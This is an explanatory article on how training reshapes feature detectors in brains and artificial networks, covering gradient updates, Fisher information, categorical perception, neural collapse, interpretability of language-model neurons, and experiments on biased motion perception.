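# How training for a task changes feature detectors, and when it distorts perception

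## Feature detectors, training objectives and what counts as distortion

Perceptual learning is a lasting change in perception that comes from practice or repeated exposure. Jenkin (2023), in *Perceptual Learning*, introduces it with the example of a radiologist and a patient looking at the same X-ray. The radiologist sees a cancerous lesion, while the patient sees a muddle of grey and white. The radiologist knows more about tumours, but years of practice have also altered the radiologist's visual system, so that faint differences between patches of grey stand out and the radiologist immediately sees certain patterns as lesions.

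Artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, change in a comparable way when training adjusts the strength of their connections. A network that starts with random connections and trains on labelled X-rays ends up with units that respond to edges, textures and signs of disease. A network's "perception" here means that it registers an input and produces an answer, whether or not it experiences anything.

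A feature detector is a part of a perceptual system that responds to one property of the input, as some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines of a particular tilt. In *Perceptual Learning*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience, Goldstone (1998) also allows for "functional detectors", meaning any process that would explain why a person handles an important, repeated pattern unusually well, even if nobody has found the cells responsible. The system's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that encodes it at one stage of processing. A later stage, the readout, turns that activity into an answer such as "lesion" or "no lesion". The training objective is the quantity that learning pushes up or down, such as the error on a set of labelled X-rays.

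### Four forms of perceptual learning

Goldstone's review sorts perceptual learning into four mechanisms, and later writers, Jenkin among them, have kept the scheme.

Differentiation separates things that used to look alike. In 1955 Eleanor and James Gibson had people practise identifying similar scribbles, and they got better at telling them apart even without being told whether they were right. Differentiation can also separate one dimension from another. Most adults find it hard to attend to the brightness of a colour without attending to its saturation. In an experiment by Goldstone, people who learned to sort colours by saturation alone became selectively better at seeing differences in saturation.

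In unitization, by contrast, a single detector comes to cover a configuration that a person once had to check part by part. Shiffrin and Lightfoot asked people to search for a target that could be told apart from the distractors only by a combination of three line segments. Over 20 sessions, each extra distractor slowed the search less and less.

In stimulus imprinting, a detector comes to match a stimulus after repeated exposure to it. After about 600,000 trials with particular three-dimensional objects, single cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, responded selectively to those objects.

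Attentional weighting changes how much existing detectors count, without requiring new ones. Shiffrin and Schneider trained people to look for certain letters, then used the same letters as distractors. The letters kept capturing participants' attention even though they were trying to ignore them, which suggests that the training had changed more than their strategy.

Goldstone argues that the task determines which of two seemingly opposite processes occurs, differentiation or unitization. People tend to learn to perceive parts separately when the parts vary independently or differ in relevance, and as a single unit when the parts regularly occur together and require the same response. Jenkin points out that a radiologist may need both, using differentiation to see low-contrast detail and unitization to recognize the look of a tumour.

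### How an error changes a detector

In an artificial network the influence of the task is explicit, because one rule governs every change. Let $E$ be the error and $w$ a weight, the strength of the connection from an input to a detector. Each training step changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The fraction, called the gradient, measures how fast the error grows as $w$ increases. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. Weights with a larger effect on the error change more, and a weight with no effect doesn't change.

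Suppose a detector receives two inputs from an X-ray: a bright spot of strength 1 and a faint shadow of strength 0.2. Both weights are 0.5, so the detector's activity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the readout outputs this as the answer $y$. The correct answer $t$ is 1, for "lesion". With the usual squared error, $E = \frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 = 0.08$, and the gradient for each weight is $(y-t)$ times its input, which gives −0.4 for the spot and −0.08 for the shadow. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on the spot rises to 0.7 and the weight on the shadow only to 0.54. For the same X-ray, the answer is now 0.808, and the error falls to about 0.018.

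If the label for the same image is 0, "no lesion", the rule instead lowers the weights to 0.2 and 0.44. If the readout multiplies the detector's activity by $v$, the gradient is also multiplied by $v$, so a detector with $v = 0$ learns nothing, however informative its inputs are. No term in the rule depends on whether the bright spot is diseased tissue or a metal clip that happened to accompany disease in the training images.

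In a network with many layers, the chain rule extends the same calculation back to the earliest detectors. In modern deep networks, engineers choose the examples, the labels and the objective, and the network learns its features during training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) correctly describes this kind of training as measuring an error and adjusting parameters to reduce it, but its claim that engineers program in which features the machine should look for is wrong for these networks. Goldstone had already described the intermediate units of a network as acquired feature detectors in 1998. Networks given only unlabeled photographs of natural scenes developed detectors for oriented line segments, much like those in the primary visual cortex. Networks that also received category labels could develop features tailored to the categories.

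According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most computational models of human perceptual learning are neural networks, because their weights change gradually, much as people improve slowly with training. This similarity is weak evidence that brains use the same learning rule, since many other rules also produce slow learning.

### A single neuron or a direction across many

Researchers disagree about what counts as a detector inside a network. The obvious candidate is a neuron, whose activity is a single number. The alternative is a direction in the space of a layer's activities. The activities $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of a layer's $n$ neurons define a point in $n$-dimensional space, and a weighted sum $u_1h_1 + \dots + u_nh_n$ measures how far along the direction $u$ that point lies. A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero.

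Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, turned to directions, which are patterns of activity across neurons, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as its own direction, and unrelated features share neurons. To recover the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

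Several groups have recently gone back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring them at the output of a processing block, after the network had mixed them together. Measuring them before the mixing reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100.

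In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons that appear to mix jobs began with one and extended it. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a firmer test, in which a judge model used a short description of a neuron to predict whether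 it would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. They too found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure is limited as evidence about feature detectors, because what matters for a detector is what activates it. In their leading example, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output each time, although two unrelated subjects activate it.

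inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for their predictions to stay nearly as good. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but many more of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the count rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. With that many neurons involved, being able to read each one does not make the network as a whole readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, but not in the neurons.

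Single neurons are decent detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to flag harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron is therefore a reasonable first guess at a detector, and a direction is a more general notion to use when that guess fails.

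### Discriminability and Fisher information

Discriminability is how well a unit's activity distinguishes two inputs, and the same mathematics measures it for any choice of unit. If a detector's average responses to the two inputs are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and its response varies from trial to trial with standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual measure is $d' = |\mu_1 - \mu_2| / \sigma$.

Fisher information extends the idea to inputs that differ by a hair. For a detector whose average response to an input $s$ is $f(s)$, with bell-shaped noise of constant size $\sigma$, it is

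$$J(s) = \frac{f'(s)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $f'(s)$ is the slope of the response curve. Two inputs a small distance $\delta$ apart have a discriminability of about $\delta\sqrt{J}$, and no unbiased estimate of $s$ can have a standard deviation below $1/\sqrt{J}$. Take a cell that responds to the tilt of a line, with noise of 4 spikes:

- Before training, slope 2 spikes per degree: $J = 2^2/4^2 = 0.25$, so the best possible precision is 2 degrees.
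- After training, slope 8 spikes per degree: $J = 8^2/4^2 = 4$, so the best possible precision is half a degree.

The formula does not include the height of the response. A detector responds most strongly at the peak of its curve, but the slope there is zero, so the detector carries no information about small changes.

### Sharpening and distortion

A change is sharpening if it makes the inputs that matter to the task easier to discriminate, and distortion if it makes the system's account of an input less accurate. A system can have high Fisher information and still distort its inputs, just as a kitchen scale can resolve single grams and still read 50 grams heavy every time.

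A biased estimate is wrong in a consistent direction. For example, Goldstone found that after people learned to sort objects into categories, they perceived the objects as further from the opposing category than they were.

A system can also lose a distinction, so that inputs it once told apart now have the same effect. At two months, infants respond to differences between speech sounds that their native language doesn't distinguish, but at ten months they no longer do. Goldstone interprets this cautiously because infants can't be instructed to listen for physical differences. They may still hear the differences but ignore them.

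An answer relies on a proxy when it depends on something that merely tends to accompany the property being judged. Doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they have seen before, even if the shared features are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Relying on this resemblance helps only as long as cases that share those features are also cases of the same disease.

Override by expectation occurs when what a system has learned to expect replaces what it registered. Samuel showed in 1981 that experience with spoken words makes listeners worse at judging whether they heard noise alone or noise combined with speech. The same experience probably makes people better at following speech in a noisy room, which they need to do far more often.

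Samuel's result is a problem for any definition that requires perceptual learning to improve perception. Goldstone defines it as change that improves an organism's ability to respond to its environment, but accepts that it sometimes makes performance worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these claims are compatible if learning is a general capacity for improvement that can fail in particular instances. It also cites a 2024 argument by Ransom and Goldstone that even successful learning can lead to bias, because its benefits are tied to the learner's interests and training environment. For example, expertise in radiology is associated with better memory for abnormal chest X-rays and worse memory for normal ones.

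The tilt-sensitive cell shows how a single change can sharpen and distort at once. Suppose the cell can fire between 0 and 100 spikes and has to cover 50 degrees of tilt. Before training, it spreads that range evenly, at 2 spikes per degree. Training on a task that depends only on which side of the midpoint a line falls raises the slope to 8 spikes per degree across the middle 10 degrees. This uses 80 of the 100 spikes and leaves 20 for the other 40 degrees, or 0.5 spikes per degree. Precision improves from 2 degrees to half a degree near the midpoint but worsens to 8 degrees everywhere else.

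A bias also appears if the readout is still calibrated to the old curve. A line 3 degrees past the midpoint now produces 74 spikes, which used to mean 12 degrees. Retraining the readout would correct this bias but would not restore the precision lost at the outer tilts, because the cell's activity no longer carries that information.

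## How learning categories stretches and compresses differences

The tilt-sensitive cell gained precision near the midpoint and lost it elsewhere because its task depended only on which side of the midpoint a line fell. Learning to sort things into categories has a similar effect on many perceptual systems. In categorical perception, the same physical difference looks or sounds larger when it crosses a category boundary than when it falls within a category. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2009), in *Categorical perception*, give the example of a rainbow, where people see about seven bands even though the wavelength of the light changes smoothly from top to bottom.

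In a network, the training error explains much of the effect. Confusing two inputs that share a label doesn't raise the error, so training doesn't push the network to preserve the difference between them. Confusing inputs with different labels does raise it, so each training step increases whatever difference in activity helps to separate them.

### Where a code needs its precision

Networks that learn from labelled data are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, an error that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, show that minimizing the average cross-entropy also means maximizing the mutual information between the categories and the activity just before the readout. This mutual information measures how much observing the activity reveals about an input's category.

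Suppose the inputs vary along one relevant property $x$, and the layer is large enough to pin $x$ down well. The layer's activity then reveals slightly less about the category than $x$ itself does, because noise in the layer destroys some of the information. The loss is approximately

$$L = \left\langle \frac{F_{\text{cat}}}{2\,F_{\text{code}}} \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all inputs, with common values of $x$ counting for more than rare ones. $F_{\text{code}}$ is the Fisher information of the layer's activity, the same quantity as $J$ for the tilt-sensitive cell. $F_{\text{cat}}$ is the Fisher information of the category, which measures how sharply the probability of each category changes with $x$. If there are two categories and $P$ is the probability of the first, then

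$$F_{\text{cat}}(x) = \frac{P'(x)^2}{P(x)\,(1-P(x))}$$

Suppose the two categories are equally likely and normally distributed around +1 and −1, each with variance 1. Dividing the first bell curve's height at $x$ by the second's gives odds of $e^{2x}$ in favour of the first category, so $P = 1/(1+e^{-2x})$. The slope of $P$ is $2P(1-P)$, so the formula reduces to $F_{\text{cat}} = 4P(1-P)$.

| $x$ | $P$ | $F_{\text{cat}}$ |
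|---|---|---|
| 0 (the boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

A small error in estimating $x$ can change the answer at $x = 0$, but it hardly matters at $x = 2$, where the input almost certainly belongs to the first category.

Suppose that only two inputs occur, $x = 0$ (the category boundary) and $x = 2$, equally often, and that the layer has a total Fisher information of 200 to divide between them. An even split of 100 each loses 0.0027 units of information about the category. The best split gives about 158 to the boundary and 42 to $x = 2$, and loses 0.0020. Because discriminability grows with the square root of Fisher information, the best split makes the layer about twice as good at detecting small differences at the boundary as at $x = 2$.

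The best split depends on the layer's constraints. Under some constraints, $F_{\text{code}}$ should be proportional to $F_{\text{cat}}$. Under others the relationship is different, but precision should still be higher where the category changes faster.

In the example, the peak falls exactly on the boundary because both categories have the same variance. If one category is more spread out, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the peak moves towards it, usually by a small amount. When one category is very much wider than the other, the peak can lie far from the boundary.

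Inputs usually vary in more than one way, and moving an input parallel to a category boundary doesn't change its category. $F_{\text{cat}}$ is zero in those directions, so precision there doesn't help with the task. With $M$ categories, at most $M-1$ directions at any point carry information about the category. A network that sorts images of the ten digits therefore has at most nine useful directions at each point, although each image in the standard collection has 784 pixels.

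All this describes the best code for a known distribution of inputs whose categories overlap. It doesn't show that a real network, trained on a limited number of examples, will find that code.

### Layer by layer in trained networks

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, looked for the predicted stretching in networks of increasing size. Using a method from experiments on people, they made a series of inputs that changed gradually from one category to another and measured how well each network separated neighbours in the series. Fisher information is hard to compute in a deep network, so they instead used one minus the cosine of the angle between the activity patterns that two neighbouring inputs cause.

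Their first realistic test used handwritten digits. Blending the pixels of a 4 and a 9 would only lay one on top of the other, so they trained a separate network to compress and reconstruct digits, then took intermediate points in the compressed form. The classifier had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 units each. Before training, the distance between neighbouring images was fairly constant from 4 to 9. After training, it peaked clearly where the network's answer changed, and the deeper layer was more categorical. Averaged over 1,650 such series, covering more than one pair of digits, every layer of a network with three hidden layers stretched the region around the boundary, and the deeper layers stretched it more.

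A network trained to tell cats from dogs lost irrelevant detail in its later layers. It had learned from a collection of 25,000 photographs and classified about 95% of new ones correctly. The researchers gave it a loop of 28 images in which a dog gradually became a cat, then a different cat, then a different dog, and finally the first dog again. The early layers followed the visible changes, and the largest change came when a tongue appeared from a mouth. The last hidden layer was unaffected by the tongue and separated neighbouring images only when they were on opposite sides of the boundary between cats and dogs. The last convolutional layers, just before it, still separated some images of the same animal, but the separation had a clear peak at the boundary.

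To compare whole layers, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also calculated how little the distances between items in the same category overlap with the distances between items in different categories. They applied this index to VGG16, a network with 16 trainable layers that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first layers scored about the same as those of an untrained copy. The score then rose with depth and was highest in the last two layers before the output. The early detectors in a trained classifier therefore seem fairly general, and most of the warping seems to happen in later layers.

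Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) checked the substitute measure in a small network that sorts points on a plane into three categories, where they could compute the Fisher information exactly. After training, the Fisher information was highest at the category boundaries, and the network was most sensitive there to movement straight across them. $F_{\text{cat}}$ shows the same pattern. The match was only qualitative, but it is good evidence that ordinary training finds something close to the code that is optimal in theory.

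### When labels make a difference

Some categories can be learned with hardly any warping. In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) investigated when warping occurs, using a network that learns in two phases. It first practises reconstructing its inputs from noisy versions, without labels, much as a person might become familiar with a set of objects before hearing their names. It then learns the labels. The researchers measured the distances between inputs in the hidden layer after each phase to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of exposure.

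Each input was a list of $N$ features, each +1 or −1. On $k$ of these, all members of one category had the same value and all members of the other had the opposite value. The remaining features were random. The researchers used lists of 10, 20, 50 and 100 features, with 1,500 examples at a time, and trained the network until it sorted 99% of the examples correctly.

When most features distinguished the categories, adding labels changed the distances very little. As $k$ fell, the labels increasingly moved the categories apart and drew the members of each category together.

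Some arithmetic on the inputs shows why. Opposite values differ by 2, so each relevant feature adds 4 to the squared distance between members of different categories. Two random values differ half the time, so each irrelevant feature adds 2 on average to the squared distance between any two inputs. For lists of 20 features, the average squared distances are:

- With 15 relevant features: 4 × 15 + 2 × 5 = 70 between categories, and 10 within a category.
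- With 2 relevant features: 4 × 2 + 2 × 18 = 44 between categories, and 36 within a category.

With 15 relevant features, the categories already form two distant clusters. Learning without labels favours the directions in which inputs vary most, and here those directions separate the categories. Thériault and colleagues compare this to learning the words "cat" and "car" after seeing hundreds of pictures of both, when the learner needs only the names.

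With 2 relevant features, random variation hides the difference between categories, and the network needs labels to identify which features matter. It then gives those features more weight and the other 18 less. If it ignored the 18 completely, the squared distance within a category would fall from 36 to 0. The squared distance between categories would also fall, from 44 to 8, unless the weights on the relevant features grew enough to compensate. This explains why, at the lowest values of $k$ in the simulations, compression within categories was strongest but separation between them became weaker.

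The model therefore predicts the largest effects when categories differ in few features but their members vary in many. But people who learned comparable categories didn't show the same dependence on the proportion of relevant features, possibly because real visual features vary in how easy they are to notice, whereas the network's features were all alike.

### Speech sounds and squares

The classic evidence for categorical perception comes from speech. In 1957 Liberman and colleagues synthesized a series of syllables that changed in equal steps from "be" through "de" to "ge". The syllables differed only in the direction and extent of a brief change in pitch within the sound's spectrum. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that listeners' answers switched quickly from "be" to "de" around the fourth sound, and from "de" to "ge" around the ninth or tenth.

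The listeners also took a discrimination test. They heard sound A, then sound B, then a third sound identical to one of them, and had to say which. Whether A and B were one, two or three steps apart, accuracy tended to peak at the boundaries between the syllables.

We can't conclude from speech alone that learning caused the peaks. Four-month-old infants are already more sensitive to differences in the same regions where adults are, and language boundaries may have formed where human hearing was already sharp. But people generally hear a difference more easily if their language has a boundary there, and English speakers who practised a distinction that English lacks developed categorical perception for it. Both findings suggest that learning adds to the existing sensitivity of human hearing.

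Artificial categories give cleaner evidence because the experimenter decides where the boundary goes. Goldstone (1994) reports four such experiments in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*. One version used 16 squares, which combined four sizes with four levels of brightness. Some participants learned to sort the squares by brightness, with the two darker levels in one category and the two lighter levels in the other. Others learned to sort them by size. Both groups then saw pairs of squares and judged whether the two were identical. A control group took this test without learning any categories.

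People who had sorted the squares by brightness became better at seeing differences in brightness than both the control group and people who had sorted by size. They improved across the whole range, but most between levels 2 and 3, where the category boundary lay. Those who had sorted by size showed the same pattern for size. Since both groups had seen the same squares, exposure alone can't explain why each improved on a different property.

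### Whether differences within a category disappear

The oldest and strongest theory of categorical perception held that people can discriminate speech sounds only by their labels. Someone who remembered only labels would have to guess whenever A and B received the same one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of assigning the first label to A and to B, the theory predicts that the proportion of correct answers is

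$$P(c) = \frac{1 + (p_1 - p_2)^2}{2}$$

For two sounds that listeners call "be" 95% and 90% of the time, this gives 50.1%, which is practically guessing. For a pair that they call "be" 90% and 10% of the time, it gives 82%.

Listeners nearly always do better than the formula predicts. According to Goldstone and Hendrickson, both adults and infants can discriminate sounds within a category, and variants of a single speech sound measurably affect how people recognize words. Performance gets closer to the formula's prediction when listeners must remember the sounds for longer, presumably because the acoustic detail fades faster than the label. A listener who answers from the label after a delay may well have heard the difference at the time.

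Training studies disagree about how much learning categories reduces people's ability to tell things apart. Goldstone found only one case in which people became worse at distinguishing things they had learned to group together. The loss involved a property irrelevant to the categories, and it appeared only for properties that people can easily attend to separately, such as size and brightness. Along the relevant property, sensitivity never fell, even within a category. Livingston and colleagues used complex drawings that resembled biological cells and found mostly a loss within categories, with little gain between them. The drawings varied in many more ways than Goldstone's squares did, so the results fit the model of Thériault and colleagues, in which compression comes from giving less weight to irrelevant features. However, the two experiments differ in too many respects to settle whether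 this explains their different results.

Labels that people apply silently during a test may also account for part of the effect. In some experiments, people were faster to tell apart colours with different names than colours that shared a name, but this advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time. It remained when they did a spatial task instead. If the advantage came from a permanent change in how the eye and early visual system encode colour, a verbal task should not remove it.

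The network results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal argue that the strong theory would be right if people could use only the final layer, where the labels are. If people can also use earlier layers, differences across the boundary should still be easier to hear, but differences within a category should remain audible. Recordings from monkeys that had learned to sort images of cats and dogs fit this account. The inferior temporal cortex carried information about both categories and individual images, while the prefrontal cortex, which is closer to the decision, was more strongly categorical.

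"Compression" can mean that precision within a category has fallen, or only that it has risen less than at the boundary. For the relevant property, the human evidence mostly supports the second meaning. In networks, the cosine measure can't always distinguish between the two because it leaves out noise. Two activity patterns may be very close together and still differ enough for a later stage to separate them.

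### Neural collapse

Artificial networks can compress a category far more than people do. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described and named neural collapse, which happens when training continues after a network already classifies all its training images correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activity patterns for training images of the same class move towards their average until the differences between them almost vanish. The class averages spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. With ten classes, the angle between any two averages approaches 96 degrees. Images whose activity patterns became identical would be metamers, physically different inputs that a system encodes in the same way.

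Neural collapse goes beyond what the Fisher information account requires. That account concerns overlapping categories, where the best answer at the boundary is a probability of one half. But each training image has one definite label, so the error keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of that label.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) that when training these two common types of network includes a penalty on large weights, the solutions with the lowest possible error are approximately collapsed, and more closely so in deeper networks. Collapse is therefore not peculiar to particular image collections. Their experiments with images and language also found more collapse in deeper networks. The proof applies to the best solutions, so a network whose training stops early may keep much more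 of the variation within each class.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), Harun, Gallardo and Kanan found that layers with more collapse were better for detecting inputs unlike the training data, while layers with less collapse provided features that generalized better to such inputs. They concluded that no single layer can be best at both, and designed a network that limits collapse in its main feature layers and encourages it in a later one.

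### When the warping helps and when it misleads

As long as the categories stay the same, the warping makes a system more reliable. Goldstone and Hendrickson compare it to digital electronics, where small variations in voltage have no effect because only the difference between two states matters. Experiments with dropout, which randomly silences units during training, are consistent with this. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal silenced 70% of the units in one layer of an image classifier, accuracy fell sharply if the layer was the input but barely fell if it was the deepest hidden layer, where the categories are furthest apart.

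The benefit depends on the boundary staying where it is. Suppose the two categories in the earlier example move to centre on 1 and 3, with a boundary at $x = 2$. The layer still has a Fisher information of 158 at $x = 0$ and only 42 at the new boundary. It loses 0.0061 units of information about the category, more than twice as much as a layer that had divided its precision evenly. As with the tilt-sensitive cell, a new readout can't recover the lost information, so the layer itself has to change.

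Animals and people show a similar drawback. Lawrence trained rats to choose between black and white, or between rough and smooth. The rats then faced a new task in which, for example, black shapes meant go left and white shapes meant go right. Rats already trained on black and white learned it better. Conversely, Goldstone and Hendrickson report that cues that were irrelevant in an earlier task are harder to learn from later, and that both effects are common in people.

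Even when the categories stay the same, the warping can mislead anyone who treats distances in the code as measures of real differences. The system may represent two X-rays on either side of a diagnostic boundary as very different although the disease has barely progressed, and represent two very different tumours in the same category as similar. Stretching can also bias estimates of a property, as happens with judgements of the direction of motion.

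The danger is greatest when a new task depends on differences within an old category. A network trained only to tell "lesion" from "no lesion" didn't have to separate two types of lesion, and its last layers are the most likely to have merged them. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest measuring how categorical each layer is, and how much the old and new tasks overlap, before reusing a network. Engineers could then keep the general early layers and retrain the later ones. They did not test this proposal, but it follows naturally from their finding that the first layers of VGG16 were hardly more categorical than those of an untrained network.

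## When finer discrimination leaves or enlarges a bias

Stretching can bias estimates, and judgements of the direction of motion are a well-studied example. When dots drift to the right and very slightly upwards, most people see them climbing more steeply than they are. People are also unusually good at noticing that such dots aren't moving horizontally, so perception near horizontal is both precise and biased. Practice improves the precision but doesn't necessarily correct the bias.

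Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues tested this with 21 adults in *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* (2025). On each trial, dots appeared for a fifth of a second. Some moved together in a direction 2, 4 or 8 degrees above or below horizontal, while the rest moved at random. In the discrimination task, observers pressed a key to say whether the motion was above or below horizontal. In the estimation task, they turned a line to match the direction they had seen.

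Everyone took both tests at the start and end of a five-day period. In between, seven people practised discrimination for three days, seven practised estimation, and seven did not practise. Practice used only the 4° directions, with 720 trials a day. Nobody received feedback, because it might have taught people to change their answers without changing what they saw.

### More accurate choices, equally wrong angles

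Szpiro and colleagues measured sensitivity by finding each observer's threshold, the share of dots that had to move together for the observer to answer "up" or "down" correctly 75% of the time. A lower threshold means the observer can judge direction despite more random motion.

| Group | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| Practised estimation | 48.8% | 34.3% |
| Practised discrimination | 47.1% | 33.1% |
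| No practice | 47.3% | 44.9% |

Final thresholds were available for 18 of the 21 observers. Both kinds of practice helped about equally, and up-or-down accuracy also improved for the 2° and 8° directions, which nobody had practised.

The estimates are harder to summarize because more than half of the sets had two separate peaks, one on each side of horizontal, with few answers near horizontal. Before training, observers typically answered about 12° for motion at 4°, but they sometimes answered −12°, on the wrong side of horizontal.

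An average can hide this pattern. If someone answers 12° on 70% of trials and −12° on the other 30%, the average is 4.8°, which is close to a 4° stimulus even though no single answer was. If practice cuts the wrong-side answers to 15%, the average rises to 8.4° without any change in how steep the motion looks. Szpiro and colleagues therefore counted the wrong-side answers separately and then looked for a shift among the correct-side answers.

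Wrong-side answers became rarer with training. On the correct side, estimates came no closer to the truth in 13 of the 14 people who trained, and in seven of them the estimates moved reliably further from horizontal.

The evidence that the bias persisted is stronger than the evidence that training increased it. Estimates also drifted away from horizontal in the control group, reliably in two of the seven people, and the difference between trained and untrained people fell just short of statistical significance. But an earlier experiment found a clear increase. In *Perceptual learning modifies untrained pursuit eye movements*, Szpiro, Spering and Carrasco (2014) had six people practise estimating the direction of motion for three days, again without feedback. Their average estimate for motion 3° from horizontal rose from 9.7° to 16°. When they followed the dots with their eyes, which they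 hadn't practised, the angle of their eye movements rose from 8.2° to 13°. Six others who practised only the eye movements showed no significant change in either measure.

The eye movements make it less likely that people had merely picked up a habit of turning the line too far. They don't completely rule out an effect of decision-making, since someone who had already settled on "up" might both look and answer too far upwards.

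### From spikes to an estimate

To explain how precision can improve while the bias remains, Szpiro and colleagues fitted a model observer to each person's answers. The model starts with ten simulated neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one direction of motion. These preferred directions are closer together near horizontal, in line with the theory of efficient coding, which holds that the brain devotes more neurons to common inputs. Horizontal motion is common in natural surroundings.

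Each neuron's spike count varies randomly from trial to trial, with a variance equal to its average. A neuron that fires 25 spikes on average therefore has a standard deviation of 5, or 20% of its response. At 100 spikes, the standard deviation is 10, or 10% of the response. In the model, training raises the gain, or peak firing rate, of neurons tuned to directions near horizontal. The extra spikes increase the Fisher information, so the activity distinguishes nearby directions more finely.

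The model then works out how well each possible direction $s$ explains the spikes. If neuron $i$ fires $r_i$ spikes, and $f_i(s)$ is its expected response to direction $s$, the logarithm of this likelihood is

$$\log L(s) = \sum_i r_i \log f_i(s) + \text{constant}$$

The model's readout, or decoder, uses response curves $f_i$ for evenly spaced neurons, although the actual neurons are crowded. Szpiro and colleagues call the decoder "unaware" of the crowding. This mismatch skews the likelihood away from horizontal.

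In the discrimination task, the model outputs "up" if more than half of the likelihood lies above horizontal. In the estimation task, it makes the same choice without outputting it, discards the likelihood on the other side, and outputs the average of what remains. If the choice is wrong, the estimate is on the wrong side too, which produces the second peak.

This last step comes from *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, where Stocker and Simoncelli (2007) used it to explain an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon. People first judged whether dots were moving to the left or right of a reference mark and then, on some trials, estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were strongly biased away from the mark. In another version, people judged whether the dots were moving towards the mark or in the opposite direction, and the one subject whose data Stocker and Simoncelli presented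 showed no significant bias. This second question didn't divide directions at the mark, so answering it gave people no reason to discard the evidence on one side.

Szpiro and colleagues showed no reference line and didn't ask participants to make a choice before the estimate. They infer from the two peaks that participants made one without being asked. Horizontal may be a natural dividing line, or the discrimination test may have suggested it.

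### Why lower noise should have reduced the bias

Leave aside the crowded neurons for a moment and suppose that the likelihood is a bell curve centred on $m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the observer decides on "up" and discards everything below horizontal, the estimate is

$$\hat{s} = m + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(m/\sigma)}{\Phi(m/\sigma)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. Take a trial on which the likelihood is centred on the true direction, 4°.

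| Noise ($\sigma$) | Likelihood on the correct side | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 69% | 8.1° | 4.1° |
| 4° | 84% | 5.2° | 1.2° |

With more noise, more of the curve extends past the boundary. Cutting off that part removes the low values and raises the average. Halving the noise therefore makes the choice more reliable and removes most of the error. This fits the data that Stocker and Simoncelli modelled, in which estimates shifted further from the reference mark when fewer dots moved together.

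Training reduced the share of coherent dots that observers needed by about 30%, yet the bias in their estimates stayed the same or grew. According to Szpiro and colleagues, earlier models of the bias don't appear to predict this result.

In their own model, the bias stays large because the decoder is mismatched to the crowded neurons. Suppose the neurons near horizontal are three times as close together as the decoder's response curves imply. Motion at 4° then activates neurons that the decoder treats as signalling 12°. If the likelihood is a bell curve centred on 12°, the formula gives an estimate of 13.1° at a noise of 8° and 12.0° at a noise of 4°. Halving the noise almost eliminates the error from discarding one side, but the total error falls only from 9.1° to 8.0° because extra spikes don't correct the mismatch.

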